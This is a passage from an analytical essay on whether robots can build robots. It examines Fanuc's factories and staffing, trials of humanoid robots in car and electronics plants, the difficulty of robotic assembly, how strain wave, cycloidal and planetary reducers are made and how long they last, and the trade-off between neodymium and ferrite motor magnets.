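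The figure of 50 robots a day may have been accurate in 2003, but it is much too low now. It would mean about 18,000 robots a year, or 3% of the 570,000 arms that Denain and Rivière estimate for 2025, whereas Fanuc claims one of the largest shares of the world market. Fanuc had also shipped a million robots by 2023, which averages 54 a day since it separated from its parent, Fujitsu, in 1972. Its output in the 1970s must have been far below that average, so its later output must have been above it.

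Fanuc makes more robots than is popularly claimed, but more of the work involves people. Jerry Perez, a manager at Fanuc's American subsidiary, gives a more careful account in Machine Design. He says robots were making robots, motors and controllers by 2001, but he calls lights-out production a "journey" in which a company automates what it can justify at the time.

### Ten thousand employees

In March 2025 Fanuc and its subsidiaries had 10,113 employees, 60% more than in March 2016. Yearly sales in yen grew by 28% over the same period. The comparison is rough because sales swing with the economy, but there is no sign in these figures that Fanuc is cutting staff as its factories become more automated.

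The 1980 forecast implied output of $700,000 per person in the first year and $1.5 million after five years. In the year to March 2025, Fanuc's sales per employee were ¥79 million, or about $525,000 at 150 yen to the dollar. Adjusting for more than four decades of inflation would widen the gap. Fanuc's figure understates output per factory worker, because the headcount also includes designers, salespeople and repair staff. But a robot maker needs those people too, and the forecast left most of them out.

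Inside the factories, people still assemble spindles and heavy units, and someone has to deal with the faults that Yamafuji describes. Fanuc designed its highly automated motor-parts factory with better ventilation because the older machining factories had exposed workers to a mist of cutting fluid, which suggests that people work in the newer plant too. Outside the factories, engineers, who make up more than 30% of employees, develop the products. Fanuc's chief executive, Kenji Yamaguchi, calls the general shortage of engineers capable of automation a serious issue.

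The lights-out claim leaves out the more than 2,300 people who work outside the factories, supporting customers by telephone, visiting their plants and managing spare parts. They work from over 280 locations. Fanuc promises to maintain each product for as long as the customer uses it, and service brought in ¥141 billion, or 16.5% of sales, in the year to March 2026.

Cost is one reason companies keep people in the factory. IBM once hoped to assemble printers without any workers, but "to get the last person out cost a ton of money", IBM manager Steve Ward says in The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002). He said IBM gained more by making its products easier to assemble. The article also describes a small machine shop that would have lost far less money by keeping one person on call. A metal-bending die broke during an unattended night, and the machine could not alert anyone.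 According to Manbir Sodhi, the engineering professor who told the story, the accident wiped out the shop's profit for the quarter.

### What Fanuc makes and what it buys

Fanuc makes an unusually large share of its robots' components itself. Its factories produce the motors and their sensors, the amplifiers, the controllers and their cabinets, and machined, cast, pressed and plastic parts. Fanuc also makes some of the equipment used to produce them, so part of the production loop is closed within the company. Its robots load the machining cells and paint the finished parts. Its small machining centres cut motor parts, and its injection-moulding machines make plastic parts for the motors and amplifiers.

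Fanuc lists no factories for reducers, bearings, magnets or chips, so it presumably buys most of these from other companies. Its general policy is to buy from several suppliers and keep an adequate stock, but its factory list doesn't name them. Fanuc's newest motors and amplifiers use what it calls the latest magnets and power semiconductors, the chips that switch large currents.

Borunte puts reducers at roughly 35% of an arm's cost. If that held for Fanuc, and the company bought all its reducers, its closure ratio by value could be at most 65%. The magnets in its motors, the chips in its controllers and the bearings throughout the arm would lower the ratio further.

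Fanuc also needs machines it doesn't make. The motor-parts factory uses lathes and cylindrical grinders, which aren't in Fanuc's product range, so they most likely come from other machine-tool builders. Many such builders buy their controls from Fanuc.

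## Are humanoid robots building robots yet?

Humanoid makers want their machines to take over work that plants like Fanuc's still leave to people. By late 2026 a few humanoids worked in factories that make humanoids, mainly carrying parts to a line where people and other machines did the assembly. The published results from car and electronics plants are also for loading, sorting and carrying. Humanoids that fit or fasten parts together appear mostly in demonstrations and plans.

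### Two jobs with published numbers

In 2025 two humanoids from the Californian company Figure worked in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes the job. In each 84-second cycle, the robot took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, where industrial arms welded them. It had 37 seconds to load all three and had to place each part within 5 mm of its target.

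Figure reports 1,250 hours of running time and 90,000 parts loaded. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) gives the same totals for the two robots together. One robot working ten-hour shifts on weekdays would reach 1,250 hours in about six months. At three parts per cycle, loading 90,000 parts would take 30,000 cycles, or 700 hours at the required pace. Figure doesn't explain the other 550 hours, when the robots may have been waiting for the line, running slowly or stopped. Its targets were correct placement in more than 99% of cycles and no human interventions during a shift, but it hasn't published how close the robots came to either.

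AgiBot, a Shanghai company, does publish success rates. Its G2 robot has a humanlike upper body on a wheeled base. At a Longcheer electronics factory in Nanchang, the G2 picks up tablets, places them in a testing machine and sorts them by result. People work on the same line. 24 часа's *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника*, a Bulgarian news report, describes four G2s that worked an eight-hour shift and handled 310 tablets an hour. AgiBot claimed a success rate of over 99.9% in its April 2026 press release, but its website gives "over 99%" for the same deployment. Over that shift, a 1% failure rate would mean about 25 failures, and a 0.1% rate two or three.

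A longer run followed from 23 to 28 June, with eight robots. OKDIARIO's *China pone robots a trabajar durante 6 días consecutivos* points out that it totalled a little over 64 hours, or about 11 hours a day, although Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes it as continuous and "24/7". AgiBot counted 64,828 tasks with 99.99% success, which implies six or seven failures. According to Chip.pl's *Roboty humanoidalne zmieniają przemysł. AGIBOT G2 udowadnia skuteczność w prawdziwej fabryce!* (2026), the robots helped to produce 17,625 tablets, or about 275 an hour.

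A success rate per task doesn't account for downtime. In July, AgiBot put the loss from downtime at below 4%, or up to about two and a half hours over 64 hours. All these figures come from the company that sells the robots, but they are better evidence than a staged video because the line was making real products.

### Slower than people

*UBTech*, a comment by MERICS, a German think tank on China, reports that in January 2026 the Shenzhen robot maker UBTech said its Walker S2 humanoid was at most half as efficient as a human worker. *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, by Jacobs, gives the range as 30 to 50% for jobs such as stacking boxes, moving parts between stations and checking products for visible defects. A person also has to change the robot's hands or tools when the task changes. UBTech is aiming for 80% of human efficiency by 2027. A company has little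 reason to understate its own product's performance, so the January figure is probably not too low.

Slow robots can still be useful if the work can wait. A robot at 40% of human productivity would take 20 hours to do a person's eight-hour shift. Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes, according to MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026), so charging wouldn't prevent such long shifts. TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) reported in November that its successor, Walker S3, can run for eight hours on its battery. Longer hours don't help on a line that moves at a fixed pace, though, because a robot that takes twice as long as the cycle allows holds up every station after it.

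BMW has the same problem with Figure's newer robot. BMW Group (2026) announced in June that Figure 03 would pick unsorted parts from containers and arrange them in a trolley in the order assembly workers need them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a "first demonstration" and gives no hours, success rate or number of interventions. In August a BMW logistics executive told the New York Times that the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

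The electronics manufacturer Foxconn planned an even smaller trial. *Foxconn's Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says* (Tuddenham and Sahota, 2026) reports that the company intended to put "fewer than 10" humanoids on an AI server line in Houston in mid-April. At a trade conference, Foxconn had shown a wheeled humanoid passing parts and fastening screws. Driving screws is real assembly work, but it is much easier at a conference stand than on a production line. The engineer said there was no timeline for moving the robots on to harder tasks.

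In November 2026 AgiBot and its next large customer, Lens Technology, planned to put dozens of G2s on smartphone lines to load and unload test stations, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026). AgiBot's robots had already done this kind of work.

### Humanoids in the robot supply chain

At its car-parts factory in South Carolina, the German bearing and actuator maker Schaeffler uses Digit, a humanoid from the Oregon company Agility Robotics. According to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, Digit carries 25-pound (11 kg) baskets of newly made parts from a stamping press to a conveyor, a trip of about a minute. It works two four-hour shifts a day and recharges in between. It stays behind a plexiglass barrier because it can't detect people nearby.

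Agility says a Digit costs $10 to $25 an hour, while an entry-level worker at the factory earns $20. The person who used to carry the baskets became a supervisor. Neither company has disclosed how many Digits work there, though Schaeffler plans to have hundreds across its plants by 2030. This is paid, routine work inside a company that supplies robot parts, but the humanoid only carries baskets between two machines. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", as Carscoops reports. He argues that simpler automation can do many such jobs for less.

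Texas Instruments has bought UBTech's Walker S2s for its semiconductor plants, and UBTech uses Texas Instruments components in its robots. MERICS sees a potential two-way supply chain, but says UBTech's partnerships with large technology companies have so far been pilots and concept tests.

UBTech's plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, has the best claim to being a factory where humanoids build humanoids. Production began on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the company's Cruzr robots unstack goods, load pallets and carry materials alongside human workers. Antena 3's *„Roboți care construiesc roboți”. Cum arată prima fabrică AI de roboți umanoizi* reports that UBTech uses collaborative arms, rotating workbenches and power-assisted manipulators for final assembly. Power-assisted manipulators normally bear a load's weight while a person guides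 it, so people are probably doing a good part of the assembly. According to MixNews, UBTech hasn't disclosed what share of the work its robots do by themselves.

In March 2025, Figure's *BotQ*, an account of its new factory, announced that humanoids would help build other humanoids that year by assembling key components and moving goods between stations. The two automated steps it described in detail were more ordinary: a machine greases gearboxes more accurately than a person with a grease gun, and a robot scans and tests battery cells faster than a person could.

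Thirteen months later, Figure published a long report on production at the factory, which by then had more than 150 workstations and had delivered over 350 robots. The report says those robots went to research, data collection, housework trials and the development of commercial uses. It doesn't mention any working on the production line. Some may have been, but Figure would probably have said so if it had met such an eye-catching goal.

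Other makers have offered less detail. Agile Robots told Tuddenham and Sahota that it was running pilots of its humanoid in its own production in Germany. According to Carscoops, Tesla stopped building two car models in part of its California factory to make room for its Optimus humanoid. The change shows how much Tesla wants to build humanoids, but it isn't evidence that Tesla will use humanoids to assemble them.

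### Why assembly is harder than carrying

A robot can usually set down a bin a few centimetres off without causing a problem. The tolerance was 5 mm at BMW and about 1 mm at Longcheer. But in a robot joint like the Berkeley humanoid's, a bearing typically has a few hundredths of a millimetre of clearance in its seat, or none if it has to be pressed in. The assembling robot's fingers may also block its cameras' view of the seat at the moment of contact, so it has to work partly by feel.

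Small errors in position then turn into large forces. If an arm resists being pushed aside with a stiffness *k*, and the part is a distance *d* from where the arm expects it, the arm presses on the part with a force of

*F* = *k* × *d*.

If *k* is 100 newtons per millimetre and the joint's housing is half a millimetre out of place, the arm pushes sideways with 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg object. That can jam the bearing or scratch its seat. An arm with a tenth of that stiffness would push sideways with only 5 newtons, but it might not be firm enough to press the bearing fully into place. For good assembly, the arm must yield sideways while pushing hard forwards, and it needs force sensors to detect when to change.

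Mistakes are also harder to notice than a dropped basket, because a crooked screw can look fine and work loose weeks later. To recover, the robot has to detect the fault, back the screw out, check the thread and try again without delaying the next station.

Assembly also takes many steps, so small failure rates compound. If each of *n* independent steps succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that they all succeed is *p*ⁿ. The table assumes 20 steps per joint, an invented but plausible number, and 22 joints, as in the Berkeley robot.

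| Success per step | One joint without a fault (20 steps) | All 22 joints without a fault (440 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 64% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 96% |

The first two rows show the two success rates that AgiBot published for its April deployment. The difference between them is a nuisance when sorting tablets, but when assembling a robot, the lower rate would make almost every machine faulty, while the higher rate would make most of them sound.

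Factories cope with imperfect steps by inspecting and repairing what they build. Figure checks its robots at more than 50 points during production, and in April 2026 just over 80% passed the final tests on the first attempt. Someone has to find and fix the faults in the rest, nearly one robot in five, and that work is much less repetitive than assembly.

### Better software or better hands?

Cotra and Lee disagreed about whether software alone holds humanoids back, and the factory evidence partly supports both. On the optimistic side, AgiBot's robots learn partly by trial and error on the production line. The company told Payne (2025), in *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics*, that they can learn a new skill within tens of minutes. AgiBot (2026) took four months to bring the G2 into Longcheer's mass production, and by July it was quoting 36 hours to integrate it with the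 line, although the two figures may not cover the same work. Figure trained a walking controller entirely in simulation and reports that it climbs real stairs without further training.

Software is also easy to copy, so once one robot has learned to seat a bearing, an update could in principle give the skill to every robot of the same design. UBTech argues that the more robots it deploys, the more data it can collect to improve them.

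The sceptical case is that hardware still limits these robots. At BMW, the forearm was the part of Figure 02 that failed most often. It had to fit three joints and their electronics into a tight, hot space. For Figure 03, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist, and added touch sensors and cameras to the hands. UBTech is developing a hand that can do several jobs, so that nobody has to swap it. Jacobs adds that Walker S2 needs more durable joints for continuous factory work. The repeated redesigns of hands and wrists suggest that software is not the only limit.

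For assembly, the sceptics currently have the stronger case. The impressive software results are for walking and for finding and placing objects, and neither shows that a robot can feel a bearing start to jam. The hardware has also had little testing in real work. A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, more than both of Figure's robots worked at BMW, and practice in simulation doesn't show how long a real finger lasts. A manager at the automation company Solomon told Tuddenham and Sahota that humanoids might need roughly three years to become fully functional in real workplaces, citing hardware limits and the gap between simulated and real physics.

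BMW's Leipzig plant may provide a more direct test. The company plans to use AEON, a wheeled robot with a humanlike body, to assemble high-voltage batteries and help make components there. Robot makers can also avoid some of the difficulty. Figure redesigned its humanoid to have fewer parts to join, and UBTech uses collaborative arms rather than humanoids for final assembly. General Motors is testing arms and hands without legs. The production loop doesn't need humanoids at every station, as long as some machine can do the work and another can repair that machine.

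## Why are robot joints hard to make?

A machine that assembles robots will need joints of its own, and joints are also the most expensive parts it will have to assemble. Schaeffler's *Production reimagined* attributes about half of a humanoid's cost to actuators, which drive the joints. Denain and Rivière expect the reducer to be the first actuator part to limit robot production.

Robots need reducers because they have electric motors. Many early industrial arms used hydraulic motors, which push hard at low speed. Makers began switching to electric ones around 1978, according to *Producing high-precision products through a process of processing and measurements carried out*, an interview by the Japanese space agency, JAXA, with Yoshihide Kiyosawa, an executive at the Japanese reducer maker Harmonic Drive Systems. An electric motor small enough for a robot's elbow might run at 2,000 revolutions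 per minute, while the elbow turns at 20. The reducer has to cut the speed a hundredfold without making the joint heavy or loose.

### Three kinds of reducer

A strain wave gear has only three main parts. The motor turns the wave generator, an elliptical hub with a thin ball bearing around it. The flexspline, a thin steel cup with teeth around the outside of its rim, fits over the wave generator. The hub stretches the rim into an ellipse, so the cup's teeth mesh with those of a rigid outer ring only at the two ends of the ellipse. As the hub turns, these two contact areas travel around the ring. The cup has two fewer teeth than the ring, so each full turn of the hub moves the cup back by two teeth.

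If the cup has *N*c teeth and the fixed ring has *N*r, the gear ratio is

*i* = *N*c / (*N*r − *N*c).

With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the gear ratio is 200 / 2 = 100. A motor running at 2,000 revolutions per minute then turns the joint at 20 revolutions per minute, with 100 times the torque, minus friction losses. An ordinary pair of gears would need one wheel 100 times as wide as the other to achieve the same ratio. Harmonic Drive's *Component Sets SHG/SHF Engineering Data* lists ratios from 30:1 to 160:1.

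Nabtesco's *Precision Reduction Gear RV* describes the two stages of the RV gear, the main cycloidal reducer in industrial arms. A small input gear turns larger gears mounted on crankshafts. The crankshafts then push two toothed discs around in small circles, half a turn out of step so that they balance. The discs press against a ring of pins inside the case, and each turn of the crankshafts moves them back by one pin. Many teeth share the load, so most models can briefly take five times their rated torque. However, RV gears are heavy. One rated at 167 newton-metres weighs 4.7 kg, whereas a strain wave set rated at 178 weighs 0.89 kg, not counting its housing and output bearing.

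A planetary reducer is the most conventional type. A "sun" gear on the motor shaft drives several "planet" gears that roll around inside a toothed ring, and the frame that holds the planets turns the joint. One stage usually gives a ratio between 3 and 10, so higher ratios need several stages. Ordinary gear teeth also need a little clearance to turn freely, which leaves the joint some looseness, called backlash. A strain wave gear has practically none, and Nabtesco quotes one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, for most of its RV gears.

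Large industrial arms mostly use RV gears, and small and medium ones use strain wave gears. Humanoid designs are less settled. Denain and Rivière assign planetary reducers to heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, cycloidal ones to elbows, and strain wave gears to wrists and fingers. Schaeffler also puts strain wave gears in shoulders. The company's two-stage planetary actuator delivers 60 to 250 newton-metres, according to Bearing News' *Schaeffler Presents Innovative Planetary Gear Actuator for Humanoid Robots*.

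### One arcminute at the shoulder

A small error at the shoulder grows with the length of the arm. If the shoulder is off by an angle *θ*, in radians, a hand at distance *L* is off by

*e* = *L* × *θ*.

An error of one arcminute (0.00029 radians) at the shoulder moves a hand 0.7 metres away by 0.2 mm. That is several times the clearance between a bearing and its seat, and the elbow and wrist add further errors.

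Joints also twist under load. In a worked example in Harmonic Drive's *CSG-2A Component Sets Engineering Data* (2014), a strain wave gear twists by 2.5 arcminutes under 60 newton-metres. Holding a weight of about 9 kg at arm's length would produce that torque, and the twist would lower the hand by half a millimetre. The joint's second encoder can measure the twist so that the motor can correct for it. Backlash is harder to correct, and it increases as the gear wears. While the teeth are crossing the gap, the motor can't drive or hold the limb, so the limb can move even if the encoder measures its position precisely.

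A springy joint can also set the arm vibrating. With torsional stiffness *K* and a load whose moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned) is *J*, the natural frequency is

*f* = (1/2π) √(*K*/*J*).

Harmonic Drive recommends a resonant frequency of at least 8 hertz for the base joint of a jointed robot, but at least 40 for a head that mills metal. Resonant frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, so for the same load the milling head needs a joint 25 times as stiff. An arm stiff enough to stack boxes may therefore be too flexible to machine the parts of another arm.

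### Screws and bearings

Some humanoids move their knees, ankles or elbows with a planetary roller screw, which pushes on the limb much as a muscle pulls on a bone. A threaded shaft runs through the middle of a nut, with several thin threaded rollers between the two. When the motor turns the shaft, the rollers orbit it and the nut slides along. For a motor torque *T*, an efficiency *η* and a travel per turn *ℓ*, the force is

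*F* = 2π*ηT* / *ℓ*.

With 2 newton-metres of torque, 80% efficiency and 5 mm of travel per turn, the screw pushes with about 2,000 newtons. On a 5 cm lever at the knee, that force produces about 100 newton-metres of torque. A ball screw does the same job with balls instead of rollers, but a roller screw can carry more load for its size because its rollers touch the threads at many more points.

The world makes tens of billions of bearings a year, but some of those in a robot joint are specialised. *Introduction of Technology for Robot Reduction Gear Bearings* (Hayakawa, 2021), written for the bearing maker JTEKT, describes the bearing inside a strain wave gear. Its rings are thin enough to bend into an ellipse, and the outer ring keeps flexing as the hub turns, which can eventually crack it. JTEKT filled 75% of the track with balls instead of 50%, which raised the load the bearing can carry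 by half. A special heat treatment raised the outer ring's margin against fatigue by 30%.

Another bearing supports the joint's output and must keep the limb from tilting. Designers usually choose a crossed-roller bearing, in which neighbouring rollers lie at right angles so that a single ring of them resists loads from every direction. These are hard to make in small sizes, so small joints often use a ball bearing in which each ball touches the inner and outer rings at four points in total. A global count of bearings doesn't show these differences, and a factory that makes wheel bearings can't necessarily switch to either type.

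### From steel to strain wave gear

Manufacturers keep their exact processes secret, but the usual way to make the flexspline and its ring is well known. The table combines this method with Kiyosawa's account of his company's Hotaka plant.

| Step | What happens | Speed and labour |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | A press forges alloy steel into a thick cup, or a saw cuts a piece from a bar | Automatic |
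| Rough turning | A lathe removes most of the metal | Automatic once someone has set it up |
| Heat treatment | A furnace toughens the steel but slightly distorts it | Automatic; takes hours per batch |
| Finish turning | A lathe thins the cup's wall, often to under a millimetre | Automatic but delicate, because the wall bends under the tool |
| Tooth cutting | Machines cut the cup's outer teeth and the ring's inner teeth | Automatic; takes minutes |
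| Measuring and correcting | A worker measures the part, machines it again and repeats | Slow and skilled at Hotaka |
| Matching and assembly | Workers choose parts that fit well together and add the bearing and hub | Largely by hand at Hotaka |
| Run-in and testing | A motor turns the greased gear while instruments record its errors | Easy to automate |

Harmonic Drive's catalogue specifies an error of less than one arcminute between input and output for all but its smallest gears. On a gear 60 mm across, one arcminute corresponds to 9 micrometres at the teeth. The gear also has to return to the same position within a tenth of an arcminute, or about 0.9 micrometres. Individual teeth can be slightly less accurate than this because many mesh at once and their errors partly cancel out.

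Kiyosawa's interview dates from the 2010s, when Hotaka made 40,000 gears a month, most of them by hand. Harmonic Drive has grown a great deal since, and its *Notice Regarding Investment to Increase Production Capacity at Ariake Plant* (2021) describes a plan to expand another plant from 150,000 gears a month to 220,000 by August 2022. That volume probably required much more automation, so the interview is a poor guide to how much skilled work remains.

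Putting the gear into a joint also takes care. Harmonic Drive advises turning the wave generator while inserting it, and tightening the bolts in a criss-cross pattern, first to half the required torque and then to the full amount. If the gear then turns unevenly, the parts may be off-centre.

### From steel to roller screw

A roller screw starts as bars of steel that can be made very hard. Lathes shape the shaft, the nut and the rollers and usually cut rough threads. Heat treatment then hardens the surfaces so they can roll against each other for years under heavy pressure. Hardening tends to bend long shafts, and a worker or a machine has to straighten them.

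Hardened steel is difficult to cut, so a grinding wheel finishes the threads. The inside of the nut is especially hard to grind because the wheel has to be small enough to fit, and it sits on a thin spindle that bends if the wheel presses too hard. The machine therefore takes many light passes. The grinding can run automatically, but a skilled person normally sets up the job and corrects the shape of the wheel when it wears. The grinding machines are also a bottleneck.

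Many makers grade roller screws by the international standard for ball screws. Over 300 mm of travel, grade 5 allows an error of 23 micrometres and the finer grade 1 allows 6. The rollers must also match each other closely, because a slightly oversized one carries more than its share of the load and wears out early. Makers therefore measure the rollers and sort them into sets before assembly, then run the screw in and check that it turns smoothly along its whole length. Machines can do the measuring and sorting because they are repetitive, but finding out why a screw binds takes more judgement.

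### How long a joint lasts

Harmonic Drive rates the flexspline itself for unlimited bending, so the life of the gear depends on the bearing inside it. The company estimates the time by which half of a large batch would have failed as

*L*₅₀ = *L*ₙ × (*n*ₙ / *n*) × (*T*ₙ / *T*)³.

Here *n* is the average input speed and *T* the average output torque, while *n*ₙ and *T*ₙ are their rated values. *L*ₙ is 50,000 hours for the stronger series and 35,000 for most others. Halving the speed doubles the gear's life. Doubling the torque cuts its life to an eighth, and raising the torque by 26% cuts its life in half. In the catalogue's example, a gear rated for 35,000 hours lasts about 38,000 when it runs somewhat below its rated speed and 9% above its rated torque.

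A tenth of the gears fail within about a fifth of that time, which is 10,000 hours for the stronger series, or five years of full-time human work. If a humanoid had 12 such gears, all running at rated speed and torque and failing independently, the chance that every one survived 10,000 hours would be 0.9¹² = 28%. Most joints run under easier conditions, but walking and falling add shocks. Harmonic Drive sets a separate limit for these. One gear in its catalogue can take a 500 newton-metre jolt lasting 0.15 seconds only 1,190 times. A robot that stumbled three times a day, with one such jolt each time, would reach that limit in 13 months.

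Nabtesco rates its RV gears for 6,000 hours at rated torque and, for most sizes, an output speed of 15 revolutions per minute. In these gears, too, the first part to fail is often a bearing, usually one on the crankshafts.

### How many humanoids could the factories supply?

Denain and Rivière estimated in April 2026 how many humanoids the world's output of each reducer could support. Their ceilings imply the following numbers.

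| Reducer | World output per year | Per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, including RV | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The lowest ceiling is about 30 times humanoid production in 2025. This assumes that every reducer goes into a new humanoid, with none left for industrial arms, machine tools or repairs, and that the humanoids have fairly simple hands. Denain and Rivière think that complex hands like those of Tesla's Optimus could triple the number of reducers per robot, and finger joints need gears so small that existing factories may not be equipped to make them.

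However, designers can swap one type of reducer for another. If all 17 million reducers were interchangeable, they would be enough for about 770,000 humanoids at 22 per robot. The estimated supply of roller screws would be enough for 1.5 million, but Denain and Rivière had little public data on them and think the true supply is probably larger.

The strain wave figure may be much too high. *Harmonic Drive Systems stock (JP3608600008)* (2026), a stock-news item that repeats a market-research estimate, gives world production of only 2.41 million in 2024. This source is weak, but sales at the Chinese maker Leaderdrive also suggest a lower total. According to Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026), the company has about 15% of the world market and earned 288 million yuan from strain wave gears and metal components in the first half of 2026. If it made 15% of 12 million gears a year,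 each would sell for about 320 yuan ($45), which is implausibly low for a precision gear. With the lower total, the price would be about 1,600 yuan. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the market share may refer to value rather than units. But if the lower total is right, strain wave gears would be the tightest constraint of the three, with enough for only 200,000 humanoids a year.

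All the main makers are expanding or say they will:

- Harmonic Drive Systems plans more capacity in North America, according to FilingReader (2025), a service that summarises company filings by machine. In November 2025 it expected ¥2.5 billion of humanoid-related orders in the year to March 2026, and thought they might double or triple the year after, as *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025) reported. Even tripled, they would fall short of its earlier target of ¥10 billion in humanoid sales.
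- Nabtesco's *New plant for production of precision gears* set out a plan to double capacity to two million gearboxes a year by 2026. If the company has done so, world output of cycloidal gears could already exceed Denain and Rivière's estimate. In the first quarter of 2026, sales in its reducer business were 28% higher than a year earlier, according to figures in Envalith's *Nabtesco Corporation*. It now offers strain wave gears as well.
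- Leaderdrive's total sales rose by 39% in the first half of 2026. It wants to list its shares in Hong Kong to help pay for more capacity, and it has started making planetary roller screws. MarkLines' *Minth Group and Leaderdrive to form JV in the U.S* reports plans for an American joint venture.
- Yiyou Technology, a Chinese company that makes complete joints, told Gasgoo it might ship more than 400,000 of them in 2026, as Gasgoo's *Crossing the million unit mark* (2026) reports. At 22 joints per robot, that would be enough for about 18,000 humanoids, more than the whole world built in 2025.

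These are mostly plans and sales figures rather than counts of finished gears, so they don't establish a new upper limit. But they make Denain and Rivière's baseline, in which reducer output doubles by 2028 and quadruples by 2030, look reasonable. A gear maker that expects orders can buy more machines and hire experienced people.

### Getting by with simpler joints

Making the gears differently could relieve the bottleneck without changing the robot. *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (The Robot Report, 2026) describes how the company presses strain wave gears into shape instead of cutting them, which shortens key steps from minutes to seconds. Schaeffler says the method cuts manufacturing costs by more than 25% and material use by more than 75%, with torque and efficiency comparable to machined gears. The claim is more credible because Schaeffler has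 supplied over two million pressed strain wave gearboxes in ten years, but those were for cars. The comparison doesn't cover accuracy or working life, and robot joints may need more of both than cars do. Each new size also needs its own expensive press tools, so the method suits large numbers of identical joints.

Skiving, a less radical change, uses a toothed cutter set at an angle to the part to peel metal away continuously. It is faster than the usual back-and-forth cutting of inner teeth, but it still needs a stiff, precise machine and expensive cutters. Roller-screw makers can also press threads into soft steel with rolling dies instead of grinding them, usually with some loss of accuracy.

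Making the gears from plastic would remove most of the cutting. In September 2026 Harmonic Drive Systems agreed to develop a resin strain wave gear with NPR-Riken, another Japanese company, according to Daiwa Investor Relations' list of Harmonic Drive's announcements. A mould can form gear teeth in seconds, but common engineering plastics are at least ten times less stiff than steel and soften when they get hot. Plastic gears might be good enough for a finger or a light wrist, but would probably wear out too quickly in a hip.

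Robots could also use fewer joints. Replacing the Unitree G1's legs with a wheeled base would eliminate 12 of its 23 joints, including the most heavily loaded ones, but the robot could no longer climb stairs. Replacing complex hands with simple grippers saves even more joints, and Denain and Rivière note that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But a gripper can't easily turn a screw between its fingers or thread a cable through a joint, so a factory would have to provide special tools or change the product.

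Designers can also accept a looser gear. The Japanese bearing maker NSK has shown a planetary gear 15 mm across that is 80% efficient and has so little friction that a gripper can sense light forces through it. Its backlash of 1.5 degrees (90 arcminutes) lets the tip of a 5 cm finger move by 1.3 mm, which is tolerable for many jobs, but the same backlash at a shoulder would let the hand move by 18 mm.

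A low-ratio drive replaces most of the gearing with a stronger motor. Many walking robots use a single planetary stage with a ratio of around 10. It has few precise parts, survives impacts well, and lets the robot sense the ground through the motor. But cutting the ratio from 100 to 10 means the motor has to produce ten times the torque. Heat in its windings grows with the square of torque, so the same motor would generate a hundred times as much heat while holding the same load. The designer therefore needs a wider, heavier motor, with more copper and usually more rare-earth magnets.

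## Can robot motors do without rare-earth magnets?

Robot joint motors usually contain neodymium-iron-boron magnets, the strongest permanent magnets on the market. Neodymium is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metals. China makes nearly all of the finished magnets. Motors without rare earths work well in pumps and some cars, but in a robot joint they are heavier or run hotter for the same torque. This is a serious handicap for a walking robot but tolerable for an arm bolted to the floor.

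### How magnets produce torque

A joint motor has a fixed part, the stator, and a turning part, the rotor. The stator is a ring of steel teeth wound with coils of copper wire. The rotor carries a ring of magnets, separated from the teeth by an air gap less than a millimetre wide. Current in the coils creates a magnetic field that pushes the magnets sideways, turning the rotor. As the rotor turns, the drive electronics switch the current from coil to coil to keep the push in the same direction.

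The force on each square metre of the rotor's surface is *B* × *A*, where *B* is the field in the air gap in tesla and *A* is the current per metre around the gap. Multiplying this by the rotor's surface area and its radius *r* gives the torque:

*T* = 2π*r*²*LBA*,

where *L* is the rotor's length. Take a rotor 60 mm across and 15 mm long, a plausible size for a medium-sized joint. With a field of 1.04 tesla and 20,000 amps per metre, it produces about 1.8 newton-metres. A 100:1 reducer turns that into almost 180, minus friction.

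A designer who wants more torque can enlarge the rotor, but other joints must carry the extra weight. Each kilogram added to an elbow 30 cm from the shoulder adds about 3 newton-metres to the torque the shoulder must supply when the arm is horizontal. More current also increases torque, but the heat in the windings grows with the square of the current. A stronger magnet has neither drawback, and it provides its field without using power, even while the robot stands still holding a box.

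### Neodymium against ferrite

The obvious substitute is ferrite, a cheap ceramic made mostly of iron oxide. A magnet's remanence, the field it retains by itself, is about 1.3 tesla for neodymium and 0.4 for ferrite. The air gap weakens both. For a magnet of thickness *m* on the rotor's surface and a gap *g*, the field in the gap is roughly the remanence times *m* / (*m* + *g*). With 3 mm magnets and a 0.75 mm gap, the field is 80% of the remanence, or 1.04 tesla for neodymium and 0.32 for ferrite.

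A flux-concentrating rotor recovers some of the difference. Its magnets stand on edge like the spokes of a wheel, with steel wedges between them. Each wedge collects the field from the magnets on both sides and sends it out through a narrower outer face. Ten ferrite spokes, each 20 mm deep and 6 mm thick, would give about 0.55 tesla in the same gap, ignoring leakage.

| Same rotor size | Neodymium on the surface | Ferrite on the surface | Ferrite spokes |
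|---|---|---|---|
| Field in the gap | 1.04 tesla | 0.32 tesla | 0.55 tesla |
| Torque at the same current | 1.8 N·m | 0.5 N·m | 0.9 N·m |
| Winding heat at 1.8 N·m | 1× | 11× | 3.6× |
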